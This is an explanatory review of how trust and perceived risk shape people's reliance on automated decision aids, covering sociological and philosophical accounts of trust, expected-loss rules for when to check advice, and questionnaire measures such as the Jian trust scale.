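# Trust, perceived risk and uncertainty in automated decision support

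## What trust does when a person relies on a decision aid

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation, but the person still makes the decision. Examples include route planners, collision alarms, fraud alerts and programs that read medical scans. Users can seldom check every output, and some outputs are wrong. Psychologists, engineers and sociologists have therefore asked what leads people to act on such advice, and trust is a large part of their answer. Much of what they know about trust comes from research on relations between people, so they have also had to work out how much of it applies to machines.

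Suppose a doctor on night duty in a small hospital orders a CT scan for a man who has fallen and hit his head. A program reads the scan and reports no bleeding in the brain. The doctor can look at the images, but she cannot read them as well as a radiologist, and the hospital's radiologist is asleep at home. She has to decide whether to send the man home or keep him overnight.

The doctor is uncertain about the outcome (whether the man is bleeding) and about the program's reliability (how often it is correct on scans like this one). Risk is the probability of a loss combined with its severity. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients like this man whom the program clears, 5 have a bleed that it missed. The risk of acting on a clear report is then a 5 in 1,000 chance of a missed bleed, combined with the harm that bleed would do, which may include death. The doctor does not know that figure. She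 has only her perceived risk, which is her own judgement of the probability and severity, and it may be well above or below the actual risk.

Trust is a person's attitude that a program will help her reach her goal when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and she relies on the program if she acts on its report or leaves the report unchecked, whether or not she trusts the program. For example, a doctor with forty people in the waiting room may rely on a program she distrusts. Verification means checking the advice against other information before acting, for instance by asking a radiologist. Verification takes time, and the radiologist can also be wrong.

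### Confidence, trust and regret

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), a sociological essay first published in 1988, helps explain why the doctor would need trust, as opposed to a good estimate. It distinguishes confidence from trust, two kinds of expectation that can both be disappointed. A person has confidence when she considers no alternative. People go for a walk assuming that cars will stay on the road, partly because such accidents are rare and partly because they would not know what else to do. Trust involves a choice. Someone who hires a babysitter could have stayed at home and knows that the babysitter may turn out badly, but hires him anyway so she can go out for the evening.

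When things go wrong, a person who had confidence blames something outside herself, whereas a person who trusted has to consider that she chose badly. Luhmann connects this with a distinction between danger and risk. A danger threatens a person regardless of what she does, and a risk is a possible harm that she takes on by deciding, however probable the harm is. A bleed is a danger to the man with the head injury, while a missed bleed is a risk to the doctor if she discharges him. Luhmann's sense of risk adds to "probability combined with severity" the condition that the loss must follow from one's own decision, and the doctor's situation fits both senses. Luhmann also writes that a person who refrains from acting runs no risk, but this is hard to apply in a hospital, where keeping the man in is also a decision and takes a bed from somebody else.

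The distinction between confidence and trust depends on what a person considers, so the same reliance can change from one to the other and back. Luhmann's example is a visit to the doctor, which a patient can see as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice of her own. The same shift can happen with decision aids. A doctor who has never thought about the software that sorts scans before she sees them has confidence in it. If she is given a button that sends a scan to a human reader, not pressing it becomes a choice she may regret, so relying on the software now involves trust.

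Luhmann adds a stronger condition, that trust is possible only where the damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Otherwise, he argues, the person would simply calculate that the risk is acceptable and go ahead. The head scan meets this condition because the patient could die, while the advantage sought is a free bed. Many everyday uses of decision aids do not meet it. A driver who follows a navigation system around a reported traffic jam might gain perhaps fifteen minutes or lose about the same. She considered her usual road, rejected it, and will be annoyed with herself if the detour is slower. She has therefore made the kind of choice Luhmann calls trust, even though the possible damage does not exceed the advantage.

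Researchers have found trust useful in explaining this kind of behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the human-factors literature, cites studies in which trust helped to explain how drivers reacted to imperfect congestion information from a navigation system. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that trust predicts people's willingness to adopt product recommendation systems, where bad advice usually leads only to an unwanted purchase. For decision aids, Luhmann's condition looks too strict, and it is enough that the person has something to lose and another option. Luhmann could answer that these studies measure an expectation of accuracy rather than trust, but his reason for the condition is weak here. The driver cannot calculate, because she does not know how often the system is wrong about this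 junction at this hour. Low stakes limit the harm from a mistake, but she still does not know how likely a mistake is.

*Trust in the face of uncertainty* (Frederiksen, 2014) lists several sociologists, including James Coleman, who take the opposite view, that trust requires the potential gains to outweigh the potential losses. The two positions need not conflict if Luhmann is comparing the sizes of the outcomes and the others are weighting them by their likelihood. For example, a missed bleed is far worse than a wasted bed, but 995 of 1,000 cleared patients have no bleed.

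### Willingness to take a risk, and taking it

Luhmann ties trust so closely to choosing that the two are hard to study separately. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) separated them in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. Writing about people at work, they defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, based on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This willingness carries no risk until the truster acts on it. A supervisor can trust an employee for years but take a risk only when she hands the employee an important account. Mayer and colleagues call that step "risk taking in relationship". They want researchers to measure it from what people do, and to measure trust by asking people how willing they are to be vulnerable.

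In this model, the truster acts if her trust is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. Perceived risk here excludes anything to do with the particular trustee, so it is close to what researchers now measure as situational risk (the risk in the task), as distinct from relational risk (the risk of depending on this particular aid). Trust and perceived risk have no common unit, so they can't be compared numerically. Still, the model explains why a doctor who thinks equally well of a program's readings of wrists and brains might act at once on a wrist reading but hesitate over a brain reading.

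Behaviour alone is poor evidence of trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may cooperate with a coworker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any betrayal. The employee perceives little risk, so he needs little trust. Similarly, an observer could not distinguish a doctor who follows the program because her hospital requires it from one who trusts it.

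Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to trustees whom the truster sees as acting with volition, and one of their examples suggests that decision aids would not qualify. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to. Weather forecasts do not change this, because meteorologists only supply data about the weather and do not control it. Their accuracy affects how much risk the farmer perceives. A program that reports no bleeding likewise supplies data about something it does not control. But a radiologist has no more control over the bleed than the program has, and nobody would conclude that the doctor cannot trust a radiologist. The volition requirement is therefore the real obstacle to counting reliance on the program as trust.

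### Trust as an attitude toward automation

For Lee and See, trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves her vulnerable. They keep vulnerability as a condition of trust but drop volition, and the agent can be a person or a piece of automation. They count technology that only selects data or transforms information as automation, which includes a program that reads scans.

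They also placed trust earlier in the sequence that leads to action than Mayer and colleagues had. Following the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, they argued that a person's beliefs about the aid, including its past record, shape an attitude. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, willingness to be vulnerable is an intention, and reliance is the behaviour. They insisted on this order because workload, the person's confidence in her own skill, shortage of time and the effort of engaging the automation all affect what she does. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A researcher who equated trust with behaviour would record that operator as distrustful.

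Lockey and colleagues instead define trust as an intention to accept vulnerability, much as Mayer and colleagues did. But they too report that people's behaviour can differ from their attitude, citing research in which people followed instructions from an AI system they believed to be untrustworthy.

### What trust changes and what it leaves alone

According to Lee and See, people need trust because a complete understanding of complex automation is impractical. The doctor could in principle study the program's test results, the patients its makers developed it on, and its record on scans like this one, but she has only ten minutes. Trust lets her act without doing so, because it reduces the uncertainty she feels and would otherwise have to resolve first. Her trust doesn't change the program, so if she trusts it twice as much a year from now, 5 of every 1,000 patients it clears will still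 have a bleed, and a missed bleed will be just as dangerous.

Suppose she distrusts the program enough to send every clear scan to the radiologist, who finds 4 of the 5 missed bleeds. Then 1 patient in 1,000 goes home with a bleed, but the radiologist has to read 1,000 extra scans. The program's error rate is the same whether or not she trusts it. Trust can affect how much harm occurs, but only through how much she relies on the program and verifies its results.

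People sometimes trust automation when they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship sailed off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Presumably the crew felt little doubt about their position during that day, even though they were wrong about it. People also make the opposite error. Lockey and colleagues describe a large street game in which teams often ignored automated advice that was entirely accurate, although they had heard beforehand that they needed it to progress. Because of cases like these, Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the automation can do, and do not assume that more trust is better.

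A person who checks everything has little need for trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who counts on another person to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car all the way. The follower no longer seems to trust the driver. Yet a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still seems to trust the teenager, and a little monitoring is plausibly compatible with trust too. A doctor who sends one clear scan in fifty to the radiologist can trust the program for the other forty-nine, but she does not need to trust it if she sends all fifty.

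### Are trust and risk parts of one decision?

Frederiksen concluded that trust and risk are alternative ways of dealing with uncertainty, which conflicts with the account so far, in which trust helps a person accept a risk she perceives. In 2009 and 2010 he interviewed 19 people in Denmark, for 90 to 120 minutes each, about whom they trusted and with what. One interviewee, Yvonne, had run out of petrol and accepted a lift from a stranger. She thought about what might happen only once she was sitting in his car, and she then asked him to pull over, although she knew no more about him than she had at the roadside. In Frederiksen's reading, she stopped trusting by beginning to weigh consequences. Another interviewee, Jack, would lend his car to his son without offering any assessment of him, but would not lend it to his daughter and gave reasons, including how she drives.

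If Frederiksen is right, the person in Mayer and colleagues' model who compares her trust with the risk has already stopped trusting. That would be a serious problem for the model as a description of how people think, but a much smaller one for the claim that trust lowers felt uncertainty without changing the actual risk. Frederiksen distinguishes the researcher, who always sees that things may turn out badly, from the truster, who does not. Yvonne's second thoughts did not change how dangerous the stranger was. Frederiksen also restricts his study to trust between persons, and he suspects that trusting a system, which has to do with performance and reliability, is a markedly different experience. His 19 interviews, with people he chose for their variety, can show that some trust works this way, but not how much of it does.

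His description fits much ordinary work with decision aids. A doctor on her two-hundredth clear report of the month probably isn't weighing anything up. Luhmann, who allows that trust can become routine, could still call this trust as long as she sees an alternative. If she has stopped seeing one, he would call it confidence. Mayer and colleagues require the truster to recognise the risk, whereas Lee and See's definition requires only that the situation contain uncertainty and vulnerability. It therefore covers both the doctor who has accepted a risk and the doctor who has never noticed it. This makes the definition easy to apply, but a researcher can't tell from a high trust score which of the two doctors gave it.

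### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would object to saying that a person trusts a decision aid. On their view, people rely on chairs and the weather without trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance. Annette Baier holds that to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill toward oneself. Katherine Hawley holds that trust depends on commitment instead. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers, I rely on him without trusting him, because he never committed to feeding me. The difference between trust and reliance shows in how people respond to failure. When a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Karen Jones concludes that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." Her wording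 allows for trust in an artificial agent with a will, but a program that reads scans does not have one.

Some of this dispute is about what the word "trust" means. Paul Faulkner distinguishes affective trust, which the other party can betray, from predictive trust, which is relying on something to perform and believing that it will. Predictive trust can be disappointed but not betrayed. Lee and See's definition requires only predictive trust, as long as the person has something at stake. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but add that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people may read motives into machines with human characteristics such as speech.

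Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that offers some evidence on whether the difference matters to users. Participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was really the same controller. Those who believed the operator was human delegated more readily when they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy. This concern had no influence on participants using the automatic controller. Trust, however, was more strongly related to delegation to the machine than to delegation to the supposed human. So people do treat the two differently, much as the philosophers would expect, and the attitude that human-factors researchers call trust still helps to explain what people do with machines. That is a fair reason to keep using the word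 "trust" for machines, though a single experiment is limited evidence.

The philosophers' point about betrayal helps show who answers for an error. If the doctor learns that the program often misses bleeds in patients over eighty, she will be disappointed in it and rely on it less. If she then learns that the manufacturer knew this and promised accuracy at every age, she will see that the manufacturer broke a commitment to her. On Hawley's account, the manufacturer is the party she trusted.

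## Working out when advice is worth following or checking

To judge whether people's trust in an aid matches what it can do, an assessor has to know which advice a sensible person would follow and which they would check first. She should work this out before watching anyone use the aid, because once she knows how each case ended, she can easily mistake bad luck for bad judgement.

The usual method is to compare expected losses. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used this kind of reasoning in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* to decide whether a person or a machine should watch a system for failures. The same reasoning also gives a rule for checking advice.

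### A rule for checking

Let r be the aid's reliability, L the loss from a wrong decision, c the money or time a check takes, and d the chance that a check catches an error if there is one. L and c must be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

A person who follows the advice unchecked loses L whenever it is wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − r)L. If she checks, she pays c every time and still loses L when the advice is wrong and the check misses it, so her expected loss is c + (1 − r)(1 − d)L. The difference is what a check saves, and she should check when

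(1 − r)dL > c.

Suppose that an aid is right 95% of the time (r = 0.95) and a check catches 80% of its errors (d = 0.8). In 100 cases the aid is wrong 5 times, and checking every case catches 4 of those errors. If a wrong decision costs 100, the checks save 400, or 4 per check. If a wrong decision costs 10, they save only 0.4 per check. A check that costs 1 is therefore worth making when a wrong decision costs 100, but not when it costs 10.

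In the head scan example, the radiologist found 4 missed bleeds in 1,000 scans, or one for every 250 he read. The doctor should ask for a reading if missing a bleed is more than 250 times as bad as having to do one extra reading.

The rule assumes that a person who catches an error then decides correctly with no further effort. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop this assumption in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker who finds an error in an AI system's output has to redo the task, which takes effort and may also go wrong. If q is the chance that the redone work is right and k is the effort of redoing it, in the same units as L, the rule becomes (1 − r)d(qL − k) > c. With q at 0.75 and k at 5, a check in the example above is worth up to 2.8 instead of 4 when L is 100, and only 0.1 instead of 0.4 when L is 10. They also give the worker and the institution separate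 losses, so an assessor has to say whose loss L is.

### Checks that overturn correct advice

The rule also assumes that a check never overturns correct advice. This is reasonable when the check settles the matter, as when a bank phones a customer to ask whether she made a payment, but doubtful when the check is a second opinion. Let f be the chance that a check makes the person reject correct advice, and suppose the resulting loss is also L. The check then prevents an expected loss of (1 − r)dL but adds one of rfL. With r at 0.95 and d at 0.8, it catches 4 errors in 100 cases. If f is a little over 4%, it also makes the person reject about 4 of the 95 correct answers, so it isn't worth doing even if it takes no time or money. As the aid becomes more reliable, a smaller f is enough to cancel the benefit of checking.

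Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) give a starker example in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, an analysis that goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. An aid is right 70% of the time, and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. She considers each piece of advice and accepts half, but she can't tell good from bad. When she rejects the advice, she has less time to solve the problem herself, so she gets only 40% of those cases right. The two together are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone.

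Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps. If she accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, her accuracy is about 66%, which is better than the 60% she achieves alone but worse than if she accepted everything. On these figures, she would have to accept more than 78% of the correct advice and reject more than 78% of the wrong advice to do better than the aid alone.

Considering advice also takes effort. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) accounts for this by adding a penalty each time the aid contradicts the person's first judgement and she has to reconcile the two. An assessor should include that effort when comparing using the aid with not having one.

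### Higher stakes with the same trust

The rule includes r but not trust, though a person's trust depends partly on what she believes r to be. Suppose she believes that an aid is right 95% of the time, and that checking it would lose her 1 unit. She should check if an error would lose her 100 units, but not if it would lose her 10. Her trust in the aid is the same in both cases. So if people check more in a dangerous job, an assessor cannot conclude from this that they trust the aid less there.

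*PA-User* (2026) simulates people reading material that may be AI-generated, and treats trust, stakes and remaining effort as separate factors. The simulated user accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on all three. The stakes range from 0.20 for simple explanations to 0.95 for medicine, and if they are set to zero in every field, she accepts everything. The simulation models how people might behave and is not evidence that they do behave this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers human review of AI systems that write software, describes a study in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. Both effects are in the direction the rule predicts, though experiments that varied the stakes test it more fully.

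### Warnings that are usually false

So far every wrong decision has been equally bad, but with warnings one kind of error is usually worse than the other. A driver who ignores a true collision alarm may crash, while a driver who brakes for a false one loses a few seconds. Suppose that ignoring a true warning leads to a loss of 100 and acting on a false one leads to a loss of 10, and let p be the chance that a given warning is true. The expected loss is 100p from ignoring the warning and 10(1 − p) from acting on it. These are equal when p is 10/110, or about 9%, and acting is better when p is higher.

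It can be sensible to follow an aid whose warnings are usually wrong. If one warning in eight is true, a person loses 100 by ignoring eight warnings and 70 by acting on all of them.

Doctors know this calculation as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's original version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With B at 100 and H at 10, the formula gives the same 9%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of low and high thresholds. Doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

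Two people can agree about the probability and still have different thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. In the example above, a person who minds false alarms twice as much has a threshold of 20/120, or about 17%. He would be right to ignore the warning that is true one time in eight (12.5%), but an assessor who had not asked about his values might attribute his decision to distrust.

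A person who can check advice before deciding needs two thresholds instead of the single one that applies when no further test is available. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove this for AI answers that come with a low-cost confidence score. They assume that the score is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of answers scored at 0.8 are correct. The best policy is then to reject low scores, accept high ones and run a thorough check on those in between. For the warning above, suppose that a check costs 2 and always gives the right answer. Ignoring the warning has the lowest expected cost when p is below 2%, acting on it does when p is above 80%, and checking does in between. The range where checking is best narrows as the cost of a check rises, and disappears once that cost exceeds about 9.

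An assessor deciding whether to act on warnings also has to use the share of warnings that are true for p, rather than the aid's overall accuracy. For example, suppose a monitor watches 10,000 pumps, of which 100 are faulty. It gives a warning for 90% of the faulty pumps and 5% of the sound ones, which makes 90 true warnings and 495 false ones. The monitor is right about 95% of the pumps, but only 15% of its warnings are true. Compliance, meaning acting when the aid gives a signal, is still worthwhile because 15% is above the threshold of 9%. If better maintenance then halves the number of faults, only 8% of the warnings are true and compliance is no longer worthwhile, even though the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates haven't changed. This is why Sheridan and Parasuraman require the prior probability of a failure as well as the rates of misses and false alarms.

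### What a run of correct answers shows

An assessor rarely knows r. She may have only a short record, such as 20 answers that were all correct. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, deal with the same problem in small trials of new treatments, where nobody has yet suffered a particular side effect. If an aid's error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is (1 − e)^20. That chance is 5% when e is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. This error rate, about one wrong answer in seven, is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.

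The bound falls below 5% only after 59 correct answers without an error, and below 1% only after 299. To show in this way that the scan program misses fewer than 5 bleeds per 1,000 cleared patients, the hospital would need to follow up 598 cleared patients and find no bleed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3 divided by the number of cases as an approximation of the bound for samples above 30.

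The same work advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the adverse events. Thoroughness matters here too, because if the 20 answers passed a check that catches only 80% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 17%.

The checking rule needs the expected error rate, not the upper bound. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes models that estimate an aid's reliability by starting from a prior belief and updating it with each success or failure. If the assessor starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, 20 correct answers bring the expected error rate down to 1 in 22, or 4.5%. With d at 0.8 and L at 100, a check is then worth up to 3.6, compared with up to 11.1 at the upper bound. A check that costs 2 is worth doing on either figure. If it costs 6, the answer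 depends heavily on her starting belief, and 20 cases are too few to settle it. Early checks are also worth somewhat more than the rule implies, because each one adds to the record even if it catches no error.

One of the models that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review assumes that the aid's ability stays constant, and the upper bound depends on the same assumption. A record from before a software update may be a poor guide to how well the aid performs after it.

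### Average reliability and the case at hand

Even a long record gives only an average over the cases in it. Suppose the scan program clears 1,000 patients, of whom 800 are under eighty and 200 are older. It misses 1 bleed among the younger patients and 4 among the older ones. The overall rate is still 5 in 1,000, but the rate is about 1 in 1,000 for the younger group and 20 in 1,000 for the older group.

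Suppose also that the hospital would accept up to 500 readings to find one missed bleed, and that the radiologist finds 80% of missed bleeds in each group. On average he finds one bleed per 250 readings, which suggests he should read every scan. But he needs about 63 readings to find a bleed in an older patient and 1,000 in a younger one, so he should read only the older patients' scans. He then does 200 readings instead of 1,000 and still finds most of the bleeds.

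The average also becomes inaccurate when the mix of cases changes. If the hospital takes over a geriatric ward, so that half of the patients the program clears are over eighty, the program will miss between 10 and 11 bleeds per 1,000. It performs as well as before on each kind of patient, but the old estimate is now wrong by a factor of two.

Estimates from narrower groups are more relevant but less certain. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The exact formula is safer for very small groups. If only 4 of the 20 correct answers concerned cases like the present one, the upper bound on the error rate for such cases is 53%. An assessor also cannot narrow the group to a single patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that nobody can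 know beforehand how a treatment will benefit or harm an individual, so individual decisions have to rest on data from groups.

A confidence score from the aid can help, but only if it varies with the case. An aid that is right 95% of the time could attach "95% confident" to everything. Kiyani and colleagues observe that such a score is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about the individual case. In its evaluation of AI tools for regulated firms, *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports that reviewers had to check 100% of a plain tool's output to stay within a set error tolerance. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share they had to check fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. The 100% figure depends on the fixed tolerance. Under the rule above, a person who has no confidence signal should treat all similar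 cases alike, which means checking none of them if the stakes are low enough.

Someone still has to test the confidence scores against known outcomes. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), this becomes harder as errors become rarer, and signals from the model alone cannot guarantee that its confidence is accurate.

### Where the rule fails

Some losses have no agreed value. A hospital may refuse to say how many readings a life is worth, and *Rational decision making in medicine* treats expected utility, the theory behind these calculations, as one of several accounts of how doctors ought to decide. The assessor can still use the rule to work out how bad a missed bleed would have to be to justify a check. If the answer is 250 readings, she doesn't need an exact value for a missed bleed as long as everyone agrees that it is worse than that. But further calculation won't settle the matter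 if people disagree, or if the harm falls on someone who never accepted the trade-off.

Time pressure changes several of the quantities at once. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A decision about whether to check should therefore account for the work left undone and, in an emergency, the harm from delay. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people check less well under time pressure, and that they rely more on AI advice in harder tasks even where it is less accurate. Values of r and d from a calm trial may then both be too high. If there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the person should start with those that save the most per minute.

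A person can also follow the rule perfectly and make worse decisions with an aid than without it, because the rule counts her effort as well as the outcome. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states, such as a bleed or no bleed, but that it can happen with three. In their example, a patient may be at low risk, be severely ill, or have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor makes the effort to gather diagnostic information before she decides. Advice can make her confident enough to skip this step, even though the information would have improved her final decision. The proof assumes an ideally rational doctor and does not show how often this happens. Still, an assessor who counts only final errors should not assume that a rise in errors means people have misused the aid.

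The most serious failures come from checks that share the aid's weaknesses. If a technician attaches the wrong patient's scan to the record, the program and the radiologist may both correctly report that the scan shows no bleed, without detecting that it belongs to someone else. For that error d is zero, however good the radiologist is. *The Checking Problem* found something similar when tools verified their own output. Self-verification reduced the share people had to review only from 49% to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only configuration in which errors exceeded the limit.

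Lehner and colleagues judged that it makes little difference if the person and the aid draw on the same knowledge, but their comparison also changed the person's own accuracy. Suppose instead that she solves 60% of problems whether or not she shares the aid's knowledge, and that she accepts 70% of the aid's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice, as before. If her errors are independent of the aid's, the two together are right 74% of the time, which is better than the aid's 70%. If she can solve only problems that the aid also gets right, they are right 67% of the time, and she would do better to accept all its advice unchecked.

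## Measuring trust and perceived risk with questionnaires

An assessor may know which advice is worth checking without knowing what users think of the aid. Trust is an attitude and perceived risk is a judgement, so assessors usually learn about both by asking users. Which questions they ask, and when, matters a good deal.

### The Jian scale

The most cited trust questionnaire is a list of 12 statements about "the system". *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how it was developed, and the journal version followed in 2000. Earlier questionnaires had taken their questions from theories of trust, so the researchers started from words instead. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust, and added others. Another 120 people rated how closely each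 of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and further participants compared words in pairs. The researchers then sorted the words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each.

A person rates each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, so the researcher reverses those ratings by subtracting them from 8. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, take the mean of all 12 as the trust score, which can run from 1 to 7. The doctor with the head-scan program might answer like this after a month:

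| Statement | Her rating | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| The system is deceptive | 1 | 7 |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 1 | 7 |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | 3 | 5 |
| I am wary of the system | 5 | 3 |
| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | 3 | 5 |
| I am confident in the system | 5 | 5 |
| The system provides security | 4 | 4 |
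| The system has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| The system is dependable | 5 | 5 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 6 |
| I can trust the system | 5 | 5 |
| I am familiar with the system | 6 | 6 |

The right-hand column adds up to 62, so her score is 62/12, or about 5.2. A researcher who forgot to reverse the first five ratings would get 4.0. A score of 5.2 means little on its own, because nothing on the scale corresponds to the program's actual reliability. The score is useful mainly for comparing groups of users, or the same user at different times.

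Even those comparisons need care, because the questionnaire includes an item on familiarity. The students in the first study judged familiarity to be unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the item because earlier questionnaires had used it. If the doctor rated her familiarity at 2 in her first week and 6 a month later, that change alone would raise her score by a third of a point, even if she trusted the program no more than before.

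### One score or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Their evidence was that when some people rated a word as close to trust, others nearly always rated it as far from distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. But this is evidence about what words mean, and a doctor who knows that "dependable" suggests trust and "harmful" suggests distrust can still think that a program is usually dependable and occasionally harmful.

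Later studies of how people answer the questionnaire point to two dimensions. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and asked them to rate the systems. The ratings did not fit a single dimension, and treating trust and distrust as separate factors improved the fit. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. The item "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both, which makes sense because a careful person may well be wary of a system she trusts.

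A single average can hide very different opinions. If one doctor has no view of the program and answers 4 to everything, and another rates all the trust statements at 5 but averages 5.4 on the distrust statements, both score 4.0 once the distrust ratings are reversed. For this reason *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the literature, objects to reversing the distrust ratings and adding them to the rest. Separate factors for trust and distrust don't prove that distrust is a distinct attitude, because they can also appear when people respond differently to negative wording. But an assessor loses no information by reporting two means, which for the doctor in the table are 5.0 for trust and 2.6 for distrust.

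According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), Jian and colleagues never validated their scale themselves. McGrath and colleagues have since done much of that work. They gave 270 people in the United States a short story about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, which had performed either well or badly. The mean trust score for the medical app was 4.66 when it had performed well and 2.66 when it had performed badly, and the gaps for the other two systems were almost as large. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations, even after accounting for the system's performance. A second study of 270 people varied whether the system had acted fairly or unfairly, for instance by hiding that companies had paid for a high place in its list.

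So the scale can detect large differences between AI systems. But participants in these two studies didn't use the system they rated or stand to lose anything, and they reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting. The studies don't show whether trust scores predict appropriate reliance.

### Single ratings and later scales

Twelve statements take too long to answer in the middle of a task. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to 30 measures, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, usually just one. One well-known published question is how much the operator trusted the automatic controller of a steam pump. Some researchers ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

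Researchers can track changes in trust by repeatedly asking short questions. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) asked 30 drivers for a spoken rating every 40 seconds while they drove a car that helped with speed and steering. The Jian scale takes too long to complete that often. But repeated questions can alter what they measure. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of mental workload in which repeatedly answering a six-item questionnaire raised people's workload by 18%.

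A misreading or slip goes unnoticed when there is only one question, whereas researchers can check answers to several statements for consistency. As a compromise, McGrath and colleagues validated a three-item version of the Jian scale in two further studies, where it predicted people's intentions much as the full scale did. An assessor who wants several ratings per session could use the short version during the work and the full scale before and after it.

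Later scales divide trust more finely. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 statements of a questionnaire by Moritz Körber, grouped into reliability, understanding, familiarity, trust itself and the developers' intentions. The *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) produced a 14-item form for people who have not yet used a system and an 11-item form for people who have just used it. Answers to the pre-use form fell into two dimensions, and answers to the post-use form fell into three. People may therefore be judging somewhat different things before and after use, and a researcher who subtracts one total from the other could mistake that for a change in trust.

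Kohn and colleagues recommend that researchers choose measures that clearly concern trust, place them within a model of trust, understand what each one captures, expect different measures to capture different aspects, and check several measures against one another. They do not name a best scale. Much of their advice amounts to deciding what to measure before choosing a questionnaire. For example, if a hospital wants to know whether doctors think a program is accurate and whether they are willing to depend on it, it should ask both questions, because a doctor may believe the program is accurate and still refuse to rely on it when treating a patient.

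Once assessors have chosen a scale, they should avoid changing it. The *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) of the Jian scale warns that altering parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity. Replacing "the system" with the name of the scan program is probably harmless, but dropping the five distrust statements creates a new scale.

### Measuring perceived risk separately

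A trust score can't replace a measure of perceived risk, since a doctor who trusts a program equally to read wrist and brain scans may still see more risk in using it for brain scans. The Jian scale partly mixes the two, because one of its statements is about harmful outcomes. If the doctor rates that statement higher for brain scans, her trust score falls, even though she thinks the program is equally capable with both.

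Kohn and colleagues' guide does not cover how to measure perceived risk. They treat perceived risk as a feature of the situation, unaffected by a person's opinion of the automation. That is reasonable for the risk in the task but not for the risk of depending on a particular aid, which varies with what a person thinks of the aid.

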